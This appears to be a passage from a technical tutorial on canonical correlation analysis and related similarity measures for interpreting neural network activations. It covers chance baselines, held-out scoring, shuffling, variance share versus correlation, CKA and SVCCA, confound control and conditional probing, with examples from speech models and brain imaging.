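| Words | 768 | 500 | 7,500 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The last two rows use the largest samples in Huo and Dunbar's comparison of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. That study calculated its scores on data not used to fit the weights, so these rows are not baselines for them. If it had used the same data for both, labels unrelated to the sound could have had a mean score of about 0.3.

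The formula assumes that the samples are independent, that the variables are normally distributed, that K + M is less than S, and that the weights are fitted without regularisation and scored on the same data. Normality matters least, because the proof requires it for only one of the two sets of variables, so the labels can be one-hot. Later work has relaxed this requirement further. Correlations among the units don't affect the null baseline, because whitening removes them. A layer that varies mostly along ten directions has the same baseline as one that varies equally along all 768, unless the remaining variance is exactly zero. The independence assumption matters much more, because words and phones come in groups from the same speaker or text.

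A real relationship can also go unnoticed among these chance correlations. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, study data with one true correlation among otherwise unrelated variables. If the true correlation is below a threshold, the top sample correlation is no higher than it would be for pure noise. The squared threshold is √(KM / ((S − K)(S − M))), so the threshold is about 0.15 for the phone case and 0.30 for the word case. Above the threshold, the sample correlation exceeds the true one by an amount that researchers can calculate and subtract. But the estimated weights don't converge on the true ones unless the number of samples grows faster than the number of variables.

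### What happened in brain imaging

Neuroscientists often use CCA to relate brain scans to behaviour, typically with about five samples per variable (counting both brain and behavioural variables). In *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024) simulated data with known true correlations and found that, at this sample size, the estimated correlations were too high and the weights often bore little resemblance to the true ones. To detect a true correlation of 0.3 reliably and keep the errors below 10 percent, researchers would need about 50 samples per variable.

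They then collected 100 canonical correlations from 31 publications. The number of samples per variable predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, without any information about what the studies had measured. Most of the reported correlations were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5.

A canonical correlation can be statistically significant even when its weights are unstable. In scans of about 950 people, with 100 variables on each side, Helmer and colleagues found a significant association, but the weights from two separate groups had little in common. With 20,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the weights nearly agreed. Anyone who names a direction after its largest weights should therefore check that the same weights appear in a second sample.

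By this measure the speech studies in the table above look small, with about 10 samples per variable for phones and 6 for words. But the number of samples needed falls quickly as the true correlation rises. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, found that results from real brain scans were also stable only with enough people per variable and a strong enough relationship. Phones and words are much easier to find in a speech model than behaviour is in a brain scan. Having too few samples is a greater danger for subtle concepts, where the true correlation may be 0.2 or 0.3.

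Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, used data from 40,514 people in the UK Biobank. They reduced 162 brain measures to 20 variables and 43 cognitive measures to another 20, fitted CCA to samples of between 50 and 20,257 people, and tested the weights on held-out people. With samples of 50, the average correlation was 1.00 in the fitted sample and −0.03 in the held-out people. With the largest sample, the held-out correlation was 0.33.

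The perfect score is higher than the number of variables alone would predict. Two sets of 20 variables do not fill the 49 dimensions of a centred sample of 50, and Wachter's formula gives a highest correlation of 0.98. But Wang and colleagues had also removed the effects of 18 nuisance variables, such as height and blood pressure, from both sets. That can leave as few as 31 dimensions for 40 variables, which probably forced the two subspaces to intersect. Interpretability researchers who regress out sentence length or loudness before running CCA also inflate the correlation this way, although the effect is small in a large sample.

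Held-out correlations exceeded those from permuted data, in which the researchers had matched each person's brain measures with someone else's behaviour, only in samples of at least 487 people. According to the paper's discussion, the first correlation was often significant in smaller samples, but without reliable contributions from individual variables on both sides. Wang and colleagues conclude that hundreds of people are enough, while Helmer and colleagues call for thousands in studies with hundreds of variables. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because hundreds of people are enough to detect the relationship but not to measure it accurately. Wang and colleagues needed more than 1,000 people before the fitted and held-out correlations nearly agreed, and with 40 variables, 50 samples per variable would mean 2,000 people.

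### Held-out scoring and regularisation

The most direct remedy is to compute the correlation on data not used to fit the weights. When the activations and labels are unrelated, the score then averages 0 regardless of the number of units, and individual scores can be negative.

When a relationship does exist, held-out scores are biased downward, because the weights contain noise from the fitting sample. Helmer and colleagues found that these scores fall short of the true correlation by about as much as in-sample scores exceed it. Reporting both scores is therefore useful, because a large gap between them means the sample is too small to determine how strong the relationship is. The upward bias returns if a researcher tries several layers or settings on the held-out data and reports the best result. Reserving a third portion of the data for the final score avoids this.

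Ridge regularisation, which adds a constant to the diagonals of the covariance matrices, reduces the inflation by making CCA rely less on directions with little variance. But some of those directions may contain the concept. In the two-unit layer from the first section, the true correlation is 1. Adding 10 to each unit's variance, about a tenth of its original value, changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −1. The noise no longer cancels completely, and the correlation falls to 0.74. With a constant of 100, it falls to 0.20. More data would not correct this, because the loss comes from the penalty rather than sampling error.

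Regularisation can also make wrong weights look trustworthy. As the regularisation constant grows, CCA turns into partial least squares, a related method that maximises covariance instead of correlation. Helmer and colleagues found that, in small samples, partial least squares weights were similar from one sample to the next but far from the true ones. They leaned towards the direction of greatest variance in each set, whether or not that direction was involved in the relationship between the sets. Sparse methods, which set most weights to zero, help only if few variables matter. In a financial example in Bykhovskaya and Gorin's 2026 paper, most of the stocks have weights of similar size, so a sparse method would misdescribe them.

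### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can also measure the null baseline directly. They shuffle the rows of Y so that each input gets another input's label, rerun the whole procedure, and repeat this a few hundred times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* notes that a formula can also give the p-value, but it requires strictly normal data and is sensitive to outliers, so most users prefer to shuffle.

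Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn the shuffled scores into a correction that works for CCA and other measures of similarity. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores, usually the 95th, as a threshold τ and rescale the real score s:

calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Calibration changes a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 to 0.11, and leaves a perfect score at 1. In simulations with unrelated data, raw scores rose with the number of units, but calibrated scores stayed at zero. Projection-weighted CCA, the score used in much of the speech work, came close to its maximum once there were as many units as samples.

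Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers, recording the highest score, repeating this with new shuffles, and comparing the real highest score with the shuffled ones. They then re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. After the correction, most of the evidence from measures of overall similarity disappeared, but the evidence from measures of whether two models treat the same inputs as close neighbours remained.

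*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), argues that correcting the maximum can remove a real trend. The chance level of the maximum depends on how many directions the activations effectively use, which also varies between models. For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend in similarity with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed depth instead, the trend kept its sign after calibration. Calibrating each layer and showing the whole curve is therefore safer than relying on a corrected maximum. The layers of one model usually have the same width and therefore the same null baseline for ordinary CCA, so chance affects the height of the curve more than the position of its peak.

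*Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with shuffling in CCA. Removing nuisance variables makes the rows of the residuals dependent on each other, so a simple shuffle produces too many false positives. Even without nuisance variables, a simple shuffle produces too many false positives for the second and later correlations, because it ignores what the earlier ones have already explained.

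More basically, a p-value concerns only the claim that no relationship exists at all. With 100,000 words, a correlation far too weak to be useful can be highly significant.

### When the samples are not independent

Ordinary shuffling also gives different labels to different occurrences of the same word, while real labels often stay the same. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline that preserves this regularity. A control task gives each distinct word a random label and uses it for every occurrence, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective throughout the text. A probe can succeed at this only by learning which label belongs to which word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy.

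The syntactic test in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* uses 364,000 recordings but only about 9,900 label vectors, one per word, and this repetition can raise the CCA correlation expected by chance. If these 45-number vectors were assigned to the words at random and all the recordings were independent, Wachter's formula for a layer of 768 units would give a top correlation of only 0.06. If the layer instead produced the same activations every time it received a given word, there would in effect be only 9,900 samples, and the top correlation would be 0.34. A real layer should fall between these extremes. Testing on new recordings of the same words would not lower the 0.34, because the weights would already fit those words.

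Control tasks remain a common baseline. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns each word a random part of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy. The survey describes the control labels only as random, but each word must also keep the same label every time it occurs. Otherwise the test would be an ordinary shuffle and would not detect a probe that memorises words.

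There are good objections to using selectivity as a score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the control task rewards pure memorisation and is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained language model, so it depends on the activations too. A layer that identifies words clearly will therefore do well on the control task and have lower selectivity, even if it also represents grammar well. Reporting the control score next to the real one is better than reporting only the difference.

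The alternative is to keep whole groups together when splitting the data. If no word type appears in both the fitting and the test part, memorised words cannot raise the score. Splitting by speaker or document does the same for voices and topics. But each split removes only one kind of dependence, and splitting by word, speaker and document at once may leave too little data. Data labelled by word identity also cannot be split by word, because weights fitted for 500 words cannot be tested on other words. Likewise, data labelled by speaker identity cannot be split by speaker. Studies that use these labels can still split by recording session or text.

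Shuffling also has to account for the groups. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or exchanging the labels of whole groups. *Multimodal Imaging Brain Markers in Early Adolescence*, a CCA study of children from many schools, exchanged data only between children at the same school. The right choice depends on the label. A speaker's age is the same in all of that speaker's recordings, so shuffling within speakers would change nothing, and researchers have to exchange ages between speakers. With 40 speakers, the evidence about age comes from 40 cases, even if there are thousands of recordings.

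## Does a high correlation mean the concept accounts for much of the activity?

A concept may account for very little of a layer's activity even when its canonical correlation has passed the checks in the previous section, so that the relationship is real and holds for new data. In the two-unit layer, where h1 = z + e and h2 = e, the correlation with the concept z is 1, but z contributes only 1 of the total variance of 201, or about 0.5 percent.

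### Why the size of a direction makes no difference

CCA finds the same maximum correlation when the activation matrix X is multiplied by any invertible matrix A, even though this can rotate the activations, stretch them in some directions and shrink them in others. Every weighted sum Xa of the old activations is also a weighted sum of the new activations XA, with weights A⁻¹a, so CCA searches the same set of sums. If the concept's contribution to the two-unit layer shrank a thousandfold, so that h1 = 0.001z + e, the difference between the units would still correlate perfectly with z.

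*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations as an advantage. The next layer of a network usually begins by multiplying the activations X by a weight matrix W. If the activations change from X to XA, for an invertible matrix A, and the weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product is still XW and the network's output stays the same. A measure that gave different values for these two networks would reflect a difference that has no effect on their output.

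The property also helps researchers compare networks. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image classifiers on either true or randomly shuffled labels. The later layers, as measured by a version of CCA, were more alike among networks trained on true labels than among those that had memorised random labels. Cosine and Euclidean distances did not reveal this difference, because each network had learned a different linear transformation of a similar solution.

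### The case against invariance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, think the drawbacks of this invariance outweigh its benefits. Their first objection is based on a theorem about layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. If the activation matrices of two such layers for the same n inputs both have rank n, then any index that is invariant to invertible linear transformation gives the two layers the same score against any third set of variables.

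The proof adds rows to X and Y until both are square and invertible, giving X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and XA = Y. The index gives X and XA the same score, so it also gives X and Y the same score. A trained layer and a layer with random weights would therefore get the same score for parts of speech. The previous section showed that CCA reaches 1 by chance in small samples, but this theorem covers every index with the same invariance. It does not affect a study with 768 units and 7,800 phones, which has more samples than units.

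They also argue that the scale of a direction matters to a network, even if the next layer could undo it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so two layers that differ by a matrix A may produce the same output now but change differently with further training. Scale is also consistent between networks. Classifiers trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components (the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary most). An invariant index gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones.

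To test similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one at the same depth. Matching layers by mean canonical correlation gave the right layer 1.4 percent of the time, and matching by mean squared correlation gave it 10.6 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Matching by their own measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), gave the right layer 99.3 percent of the time.

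This result is weaker evidence against CCA than it looks, because the layers of an image classifier differ in size. Larger layers correlate more highly by chance, so a large layer can look like the best match for many others. When the researchers repeated the test on translation transformers, whose layers all have the same width, the mean squared canonical correlation identified the correct match 88 to 95 percent of the time, depending on where in the layer they took the activations. Linear CKA did so 74 to 96 percent of the time. The speech models in the earlier sections are also mostly transformers.

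Canonical correlations don't change when the activations undergo an invertible linear transformation, which suits some questions about labelled concepts but not others. A linear probe can rescale the activations, so a measure of decodability should ignore their scale, but a measure of how much activity a concept accounts for must depend on it. Tyler (1982), in *On the Optimality of the Simultaneous Redundancy Transformations*, points out that total variance changes under most invertible transformations. An index calculated from the canonical correlations alone therefore cannot distinguish a concept that accounts for most of a layer's variance from one that accounts for very little.

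### Measures that take variance into account

Stewart and Love proposed the redundancy index in 1968 to deal with this problem. For activations X and labels Y, it is

redundancy of X given Y = Σᵢ vᵢ ρᵢ²

where ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation and vᵢ is the fraction of the total variance of the activations that the i-th activation variate accounts for. Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) explains how to calculate vᵢ: correlate every unit with the variate, square the correlations and average them. In the two-unit layer, the correlations are 0.0995 and 0, so the average of their squares is about 0.005. As ρ is 1, the redundancy is about 0.5 percent.

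Tyler gives an equivalent formula that does not require CCA at all:

redundancy of X given Y = tr(Σxy Σyy⁻¹ Σyx) / tr(Σxx)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σyx is Σxy with its rows and columns exchanged. The formula gives the variance share, which is the fraction of the variance in the activations that a linear regression on the labels predicts. For one-hot labels, it is the variance of the class averages, summed over the units and divided by the total variance. The regression predicts activations from labels, as an encoding probe does, whereas an ordinary probe predicts labels from activations. The direction matters a great deal here, since the concept predicts 0.5 percent of the variance in the two units, while they predict 100 percent of the variance in the concept.

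SVCCA, the variant that Saphra and Lopez used, has three steps:

1. Find the principal components of each set of variables.
2. Keep the largest components until they account for 99 percent of the variance, and discard the rest.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain, and average the correlations.

Raghu and colleagues included the second step because they thought many low-variance directions were mostly noise. As evidence, they showed that 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a 512-unit layer. But they had chosen those 25 for their high correlation between two networks, so the result does not show that the directions with the most variance are the useful ones.

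In the two-unit layer, the concept lies along the low-variance direction. The two principal components have variances of about 200.5 and 0.5, so the first accounts for 99.75 percent of the total. This exceeds SVCCA's 99 percent threshold, so SVCCA discards the second component, and the first has a correlation of only 0.05 with z. With a threshold of 99.8 percent, SVCCA would keep both components and the score would be 1.00. The appendix to the SVCCA paper states the rule differently, applying the 99 percent to singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. The first component accounts for only 95 percent of the sum of the singular values, so under this rule SVCCA keeps both components and the score is again 1.00. Comparing SVCCA scores between papers therefore requires checking which rule each paper's code follows.

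The formula for projection-weighted CCA, the weighted mean from the speech studies, is

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

In this formula, hᵢ is the i-th activation variate, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is unit j's column of activations. The weight αᵢ is large if the variate overlaps strongly with the units' activations. Morcos and colleagues introduced the weights after noticing that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had settled. They concluded that those directions were probably noise and should count for less.

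With a single label, there is only one canonical correlation, so weighting cannot change the average, and the two-unit layer scores 1.00. The average leaves out the layer's second direction, which is made up entirely of e, because there is no second label to pair with it. Its weight would be 20, against 1 for the concept, so including it with a correlation of 0 would reduce the score to 1/21, or about 0.05. Kornblith and colleagues show that if the average covers every direction, and both the overlaps and the correlations are squared, the result is the R² of a regression from labels to activations. In this example, that R² is 1/201, the same as the concept's share of the variance.

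The speech studies have the same gap between correlation and share of variance. Labels for 39 phones give at most 38 canonical correlations, so a projection-weighted score covers at most 38 directions in a 768-dimensional layer. The score could be 0.9 whether those directions account for 1 percent or 50 percent of the layer's variance.

Linear CKA, the measure that Kornblith and colleagues recommend, does not whiten the data:

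CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The columns of X and Y must be centred, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Both CKA and the mean squared canonical correlation combine the squared correlations between each principal component of the activations and each principal component of the labels. The mean squared canonical correlation weights all these pairs equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of its two components' variances. For the two-unit layer, the squared covariances with z add up to 1 and the norm of the layer's covariance matrix is about 200.5, so CKA is 0.005.

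Regularised CCA lies between ordinary CCA and linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, increasing the ridge constants gradually turns the mean squared canonical correlation into linear CKA. A component with variance λ gets a weight of λ / (λ + κ), where κ is the ridge constant. A regularised score therefore depends partly on whether a concept is decodable and partly on how prominent it is. The ridge constant sets the balance between the two, and the researcher may have chosen it only to reduce overfitting.

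CKA also needs a null baseline. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared matrices of random numbers and found that standard CKA rises towards 1 as the number of features outgrows the number of samples. According to an approximation they quote, two unrelated sets of 768 random features would score about 0.43 on 1,000 samples. Shuffling magnetic recordings of brain activity did not change the standard CKA score. A debiased version of CKA correctly gave about zero for random and shuffled data.

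### The same concept before and after amplification

The table gives each measure for the two-unit layer and for a second layer whose units are 100(h1 − h2) and h2. The second layer is an invertible linear transformation of the first, so it contains the same information.

| Measure | Two-unit layer | Concept amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
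| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Variance share (redundancy) | 0.5% | 99% |
| Linear CKA | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The canonical correlation and its projection-weighted version show that some direction in the layer matches the concept. The other measures change so much because they depend on how prominent that direction is. They are not all on the same scale. The SVCCA score is a correlation, so it should be squared, giving 0.0025, before it is compared with a share of variance. The redundancy index also depends on whether the units are standardized. Brainder's method would give 50 percent for the amplified layer, because it works with correlations and so treats both units as equally large.

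In large language models, a few directions can dominate any measure of this kind. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, the first principal component accounts for 21 percent of the variance in layer 1, between 91 and 93 percent in layers 3 to 7, and 45 percent in layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it never accounts for much more than 5 percent.

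Suppose a concept accounts for a tenth of the variance outside this component in every layer, and none of the variance within it. Its share of the total variance would fall from 7.9 percent in layer 1 to 0.7 percent in layer 4 only because the variance along an unrelated direction grew. The variance share is therefore worth reporting both with and without the dominant components.

### Can a small variance share still matter to the network?

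A network can easily produce the amplified layer in the table, using one unit with weights 100 and −100 and another with weights 0 and 1. A concept that accounts for very little of the activity in one layer can therefore account for most of it in the next, or determine the output directly.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues,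 2025).

To check that the networks used both features, the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, then shifted the activations by positive or negative multiples of that difference. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test input, and only very large shifts affected its answers about the easy feature. Reversing the answers took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, so the output layer was evidently more sensitive to the direction with less variance. When the researchers kept only the two largest principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Discarding low-variance directions, as SVCCA does, can therefore remove a feature that the network uses.

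In these experiments, the share of variance a feature explained depended partly on how the network was trained. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the hard and easy features, and features that were rare in the training data explained less variance than common ones. Here the canonical correlation would be a better guide than the variance share to the two features' equal roles, since a linear output layer could read both without error. But this conclusion depends on knowing that the network had learned to output both features.

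Large networks also have directions with a lot of variance and little influence. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) found that two directions account for 90 percent of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Removing the variation along both did not noticeably harm the model's performance on a test passage. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which hold 99 percent of it, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 29 to 269. Quemy also pushed the activations by the same distance in different directions. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's predictions about a fifth as much as pushes in random directions, and about a fiftieth as much as pushes in directions chosen for their effect on the output.

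GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy tested, variance is more spread out, and the highest-variance directions are roughly the ones that affect the output most. Variance is sometimes a reasonable guide to influence, but the activations alone don't show whether this holds for a given layer.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) suggests that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. This formula explains why variance share alone is not enough to judge importance, although the paper's evidence for it is puzzling. The paper reports that sensitivity is about the same for all of GPT-2's 768 dimensions and concludes that importance is spread widely. But if sensitivity were uniform, the formula would make importance as concentrated as variance. Quemy's finding that the output is least sensitive to the highest-variance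 directions fits the formula better.

Anthropic found a similar result in its Claude models. A set of internal patterns that it calls the J-space is smaller in magnitude than other representations, but the model's performance on certain tasks depends on it. When researchers prevented Claude from using these patterns, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic describes as its "higher-order cognitive functions".

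The share of variance a concept accounts for still helps predict how strongly the concept will affect the results of other methods. Measures based on distances or angles between activations mostly reflect the directions with the most variance. That may be why WavLM did better than wav2vec 2.0 at matching spoken words by angle. Word identity could account for more of the variance in WavLM without being easier to decode. Pasad and colleagues could check this by computing the variance share from the activations and labels they already have.

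To predict a concept's influence on the output, researchers have to account for every later layer. Quemy reduced the activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 to 64 directions and let the rest of the network run as usual. Perplexity was 264 when the directions were those that would most affect the output if the final readout were applied directly to layer 6, and 130 when they were those with the most variance. The first method did worse because the layers in between amplify directions that have little effect on the final readout when it is applied directly.

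## Could the correlation come from something else that varies with the concept?

A layer's activations may correlate with a concept only because they contain information about a confound, something else that varies with the concept. Using a larger sample or scoring on held-out data won't reveal this, because the association is real and reappears in new data from the same source.

Part of speech is the standard example. Most words nearly always belong to the same grammatical category, so you can usually tell a word's part of speech without seeing the sentence. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe for grammatical categories may therefore rely mainly on word identity. This is clearest at the input layer of a language model, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. That layer contains no information about grammar in context, but its activations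 still correlate with part-of-speech labels.

### Different layers with the same correlation

Let c be the concept and z the confound, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. (In the two-unit layer of the earlier sections, z was the concept itself.) To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the layer has a single unit x, so its canonical correlation with c is the ordinary correlation between x and c.

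Controlling for z means removing from both x and c whatever a linear regression on z predicts, then correlating what remains. The result is the partial correlation. If r stands for the correlation between two variables, it is

partial corr(x, c) = (r_xc − r_xz · r_cz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_cz²))

The table gives the correlations that a researcher would observe for four layers.

| The unit carries | Measurement error in | x and c | x and z | c and z | x and c, controlling for z |
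|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only z | neither | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
| c with noise | neither | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| only z | z | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| only c | c | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Controlling for z works well if the researcher can measure z exactly. When the unit carries only z and a trace of independent noise, the correlation falls from 0.90 to 0. (Without the noise, no variation would be left to correlate.) When the unit carries c with some noise, a correlation of 0.67 remains.

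But suppose the unit carries only z, and the researcher's measure of z correlates at 0.9 with the true z. Controlling for this measure removes only part of the confound, and the remaining correlation with c is again 0.67. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the controlled value whether the unit carries the concept or an imperfectly measured confound.

The reverse check, controlling for c and testing whether x still correlates with z, can separate these two layers only if the labels for c are error-free. The remaining correlation is then 0 if the unit carries c with noise and 0.67 if it carries only z. But if the unit carries c perfectly and the annotators' labels correlate at 0.9 with the true concept, all three observed correlations are the same as for a unit that carries only a badly measured z. If the variables are normally distributed, no analysis of these three variables could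 distinguish those two cases.

A measure that correlates at 0.9 with the true variable has a reliability of 0.81, meaning that 81 percent of its variance reflects that variable. Psychologists usually consider this acceptable. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show that controlling for a less reliable measure can leave much of a correlation in place. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 92 percent of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths after controlling for the heat ratings.

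More data make this error more likely, because a large sample makes even a small leftover correlation significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 cases and correlations of only 0.2 with the confound, researchers would find a spurious unique relationship 25 percent of the time at a reliability of 0.8 and 76 percent of the time at a reliability of 0.4, instead of the nominal 5 percent. Interpretability datasets often have more than 100,000 rows, so a correlation that remains significant after controlling for a confound is weak evidence unless the researcher knows the confound exactly, such as which word is in the text.

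### Partial CCA

Partial CCA applies the same control to whole sets of variables. Wu, Knight and Ombao (2026), in *Partial Wavelet Canonical Coherence for Nonstationary Signals with High Dimensional Confounders*, credit it to a 1969 paper by Rao. The confounds go into a third matrix, Z, with the same n rows as X and Y, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Regress every column of X on Z and keep the residuals, the part that Z does not predict.
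2. Do the same for every column of Y.
3. Run CCA on the two sets of residuals.

One can also skip the residuals and adjust the covariances directly. The covariance between activations and labels becomes

Σxy·z = Σxy − Σxz Σzz⁻¹ Σzy

and Σxx and Σyy change in the same way. The rest of the calculation is ordinary CCA.

If Z is a one-hot coding of word identity, regression on Z predicts the average for each word. Partial CCA then subtracts the word's average vector from each activation vector, so the remaining correlation comes from differences between occurrences of the same word. For "light", it depends on whether the activations differ between its uses as a noun and as an adjective. Words that occur only once or always have the same tag add nothing to the covariance between activations and tags.

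Subtracting each word's average can't be used as a control with the syntactic vectors in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*. Those vectors are the same for every occurrence of a word, so the subtraction leaves only zeros. This control needs labels from an annotated text, where a word's tag depends on the sentence.

Partial CCA removes only the linear effects of a confound. One-hot coding lets it remove the average effect of each category, but a numerical confound such as loudness may affect the activations nonlinearly, and part of that effect will remain.

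Winkler and colleagues distinguish partial CCA from two variants. Part CCA removes Z from only one side, and bipartial CCA removes one set of confounds from the activations and another from the labels. To shuffle residuals correctly, they first convert them to n − R coordinates, because with n rows and R confounds the residuals occupy only n − R dimensions. Each of these coordinates mixes the original rows, so shuffling them can't take account of groups such as recordings by the same speaker. For grouped data they use another conversion, which drops R rows and matches each coordinate to one of the remaining rows.

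### Unique and common variance

A partial correlation can make a small contribution look large, because it is based only on the variance that the confound leaves unexplained. For the unit that carries c with noise, the confound z and x each predict 81 percent of the variance in c on their own. Together they predict 89.5 percent, so x adds 8.5 percentage points. The partial correlation for this same gain is 0.67. Its square is 0.45, and 45 percent of the 19 percentage points that z leaves unexplained is about 8.5 points.

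Variance partitioning reports these amounts directly. For two sets of predictors A and B, *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) gives the formulas

unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)

common to A and B = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

In the example, 8.5 percent of the variance in c is unique to x, 8.5 percent is unique to z, and 72.5 percent is common to both.

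Neuroscientists use this method to find which information in a language model predicts brain activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) sorted features from layer 24 of GPT-2 XL into types such as semantic and lexical. All the features together explained 9.2 percent of the variance in brain activity. Just over half of this explained variance was unique to the semantic features, 28 percent was shared between types, and none was unique to the lexical features. The result supports a special role for the semantic features, but it does not rule out a role for the lexical ones, because whatever they predict may be in the shared 28 percent.

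The unique and common parts of the explained variance also need a null baseline. To build one, *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) shuffles the data 1,000 times and repeats the partition after each shuffle. It shuffles in blocks to preserve the similarity between neighbouring moments.

The common part can also be negative, so "common variance" is a slightly misleading name. In the two-unit layer from the first section, unit 1 alone predicts about 1 percent of the variance in the concept, unit 2 alone predicts none, and together they predict all of it. The formula gives a common part of −99 percent. Statisticians call this suppression, where one variable improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another. It also occurs in real data. In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, every common part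 that involved gender was negative. There may therefore be a large overlap even when the common part is near zero, because suppression can cancel it out.

### Conditional probing

Probing studies often control for word identity by training one probe on the layer and another on word vectors that ignore context, then reporting the first probe's performance minus the second's. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) show in *Conditional probing* why this can go wrong. A layer might contain the part of speech only for words whose identity does not determine it. Such words are fairly rare, so the layer would do worse than the word vectors and get a negative score, even though it contains the grammatical information that the word vectors lack.

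Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

conditional score = performance(baseline and layer) − performance(baseline alone)

The layer's score then reflects whatever it adds to the baseline, and does not fall if the layer lacks information the baseline already supplies. This is how variance partitioning calculates the unique part, but any measure of performance can replace R². Hewitt and colleagues use the probe's cross-entropy, so the gain is in bits. They define the gain as the reduction in uncertainty that a chosen family of probes can achieve, here linear ones. If any probe were allowed, no layer could add anything to the complete sentence, because the network computes every activation from the sentence.

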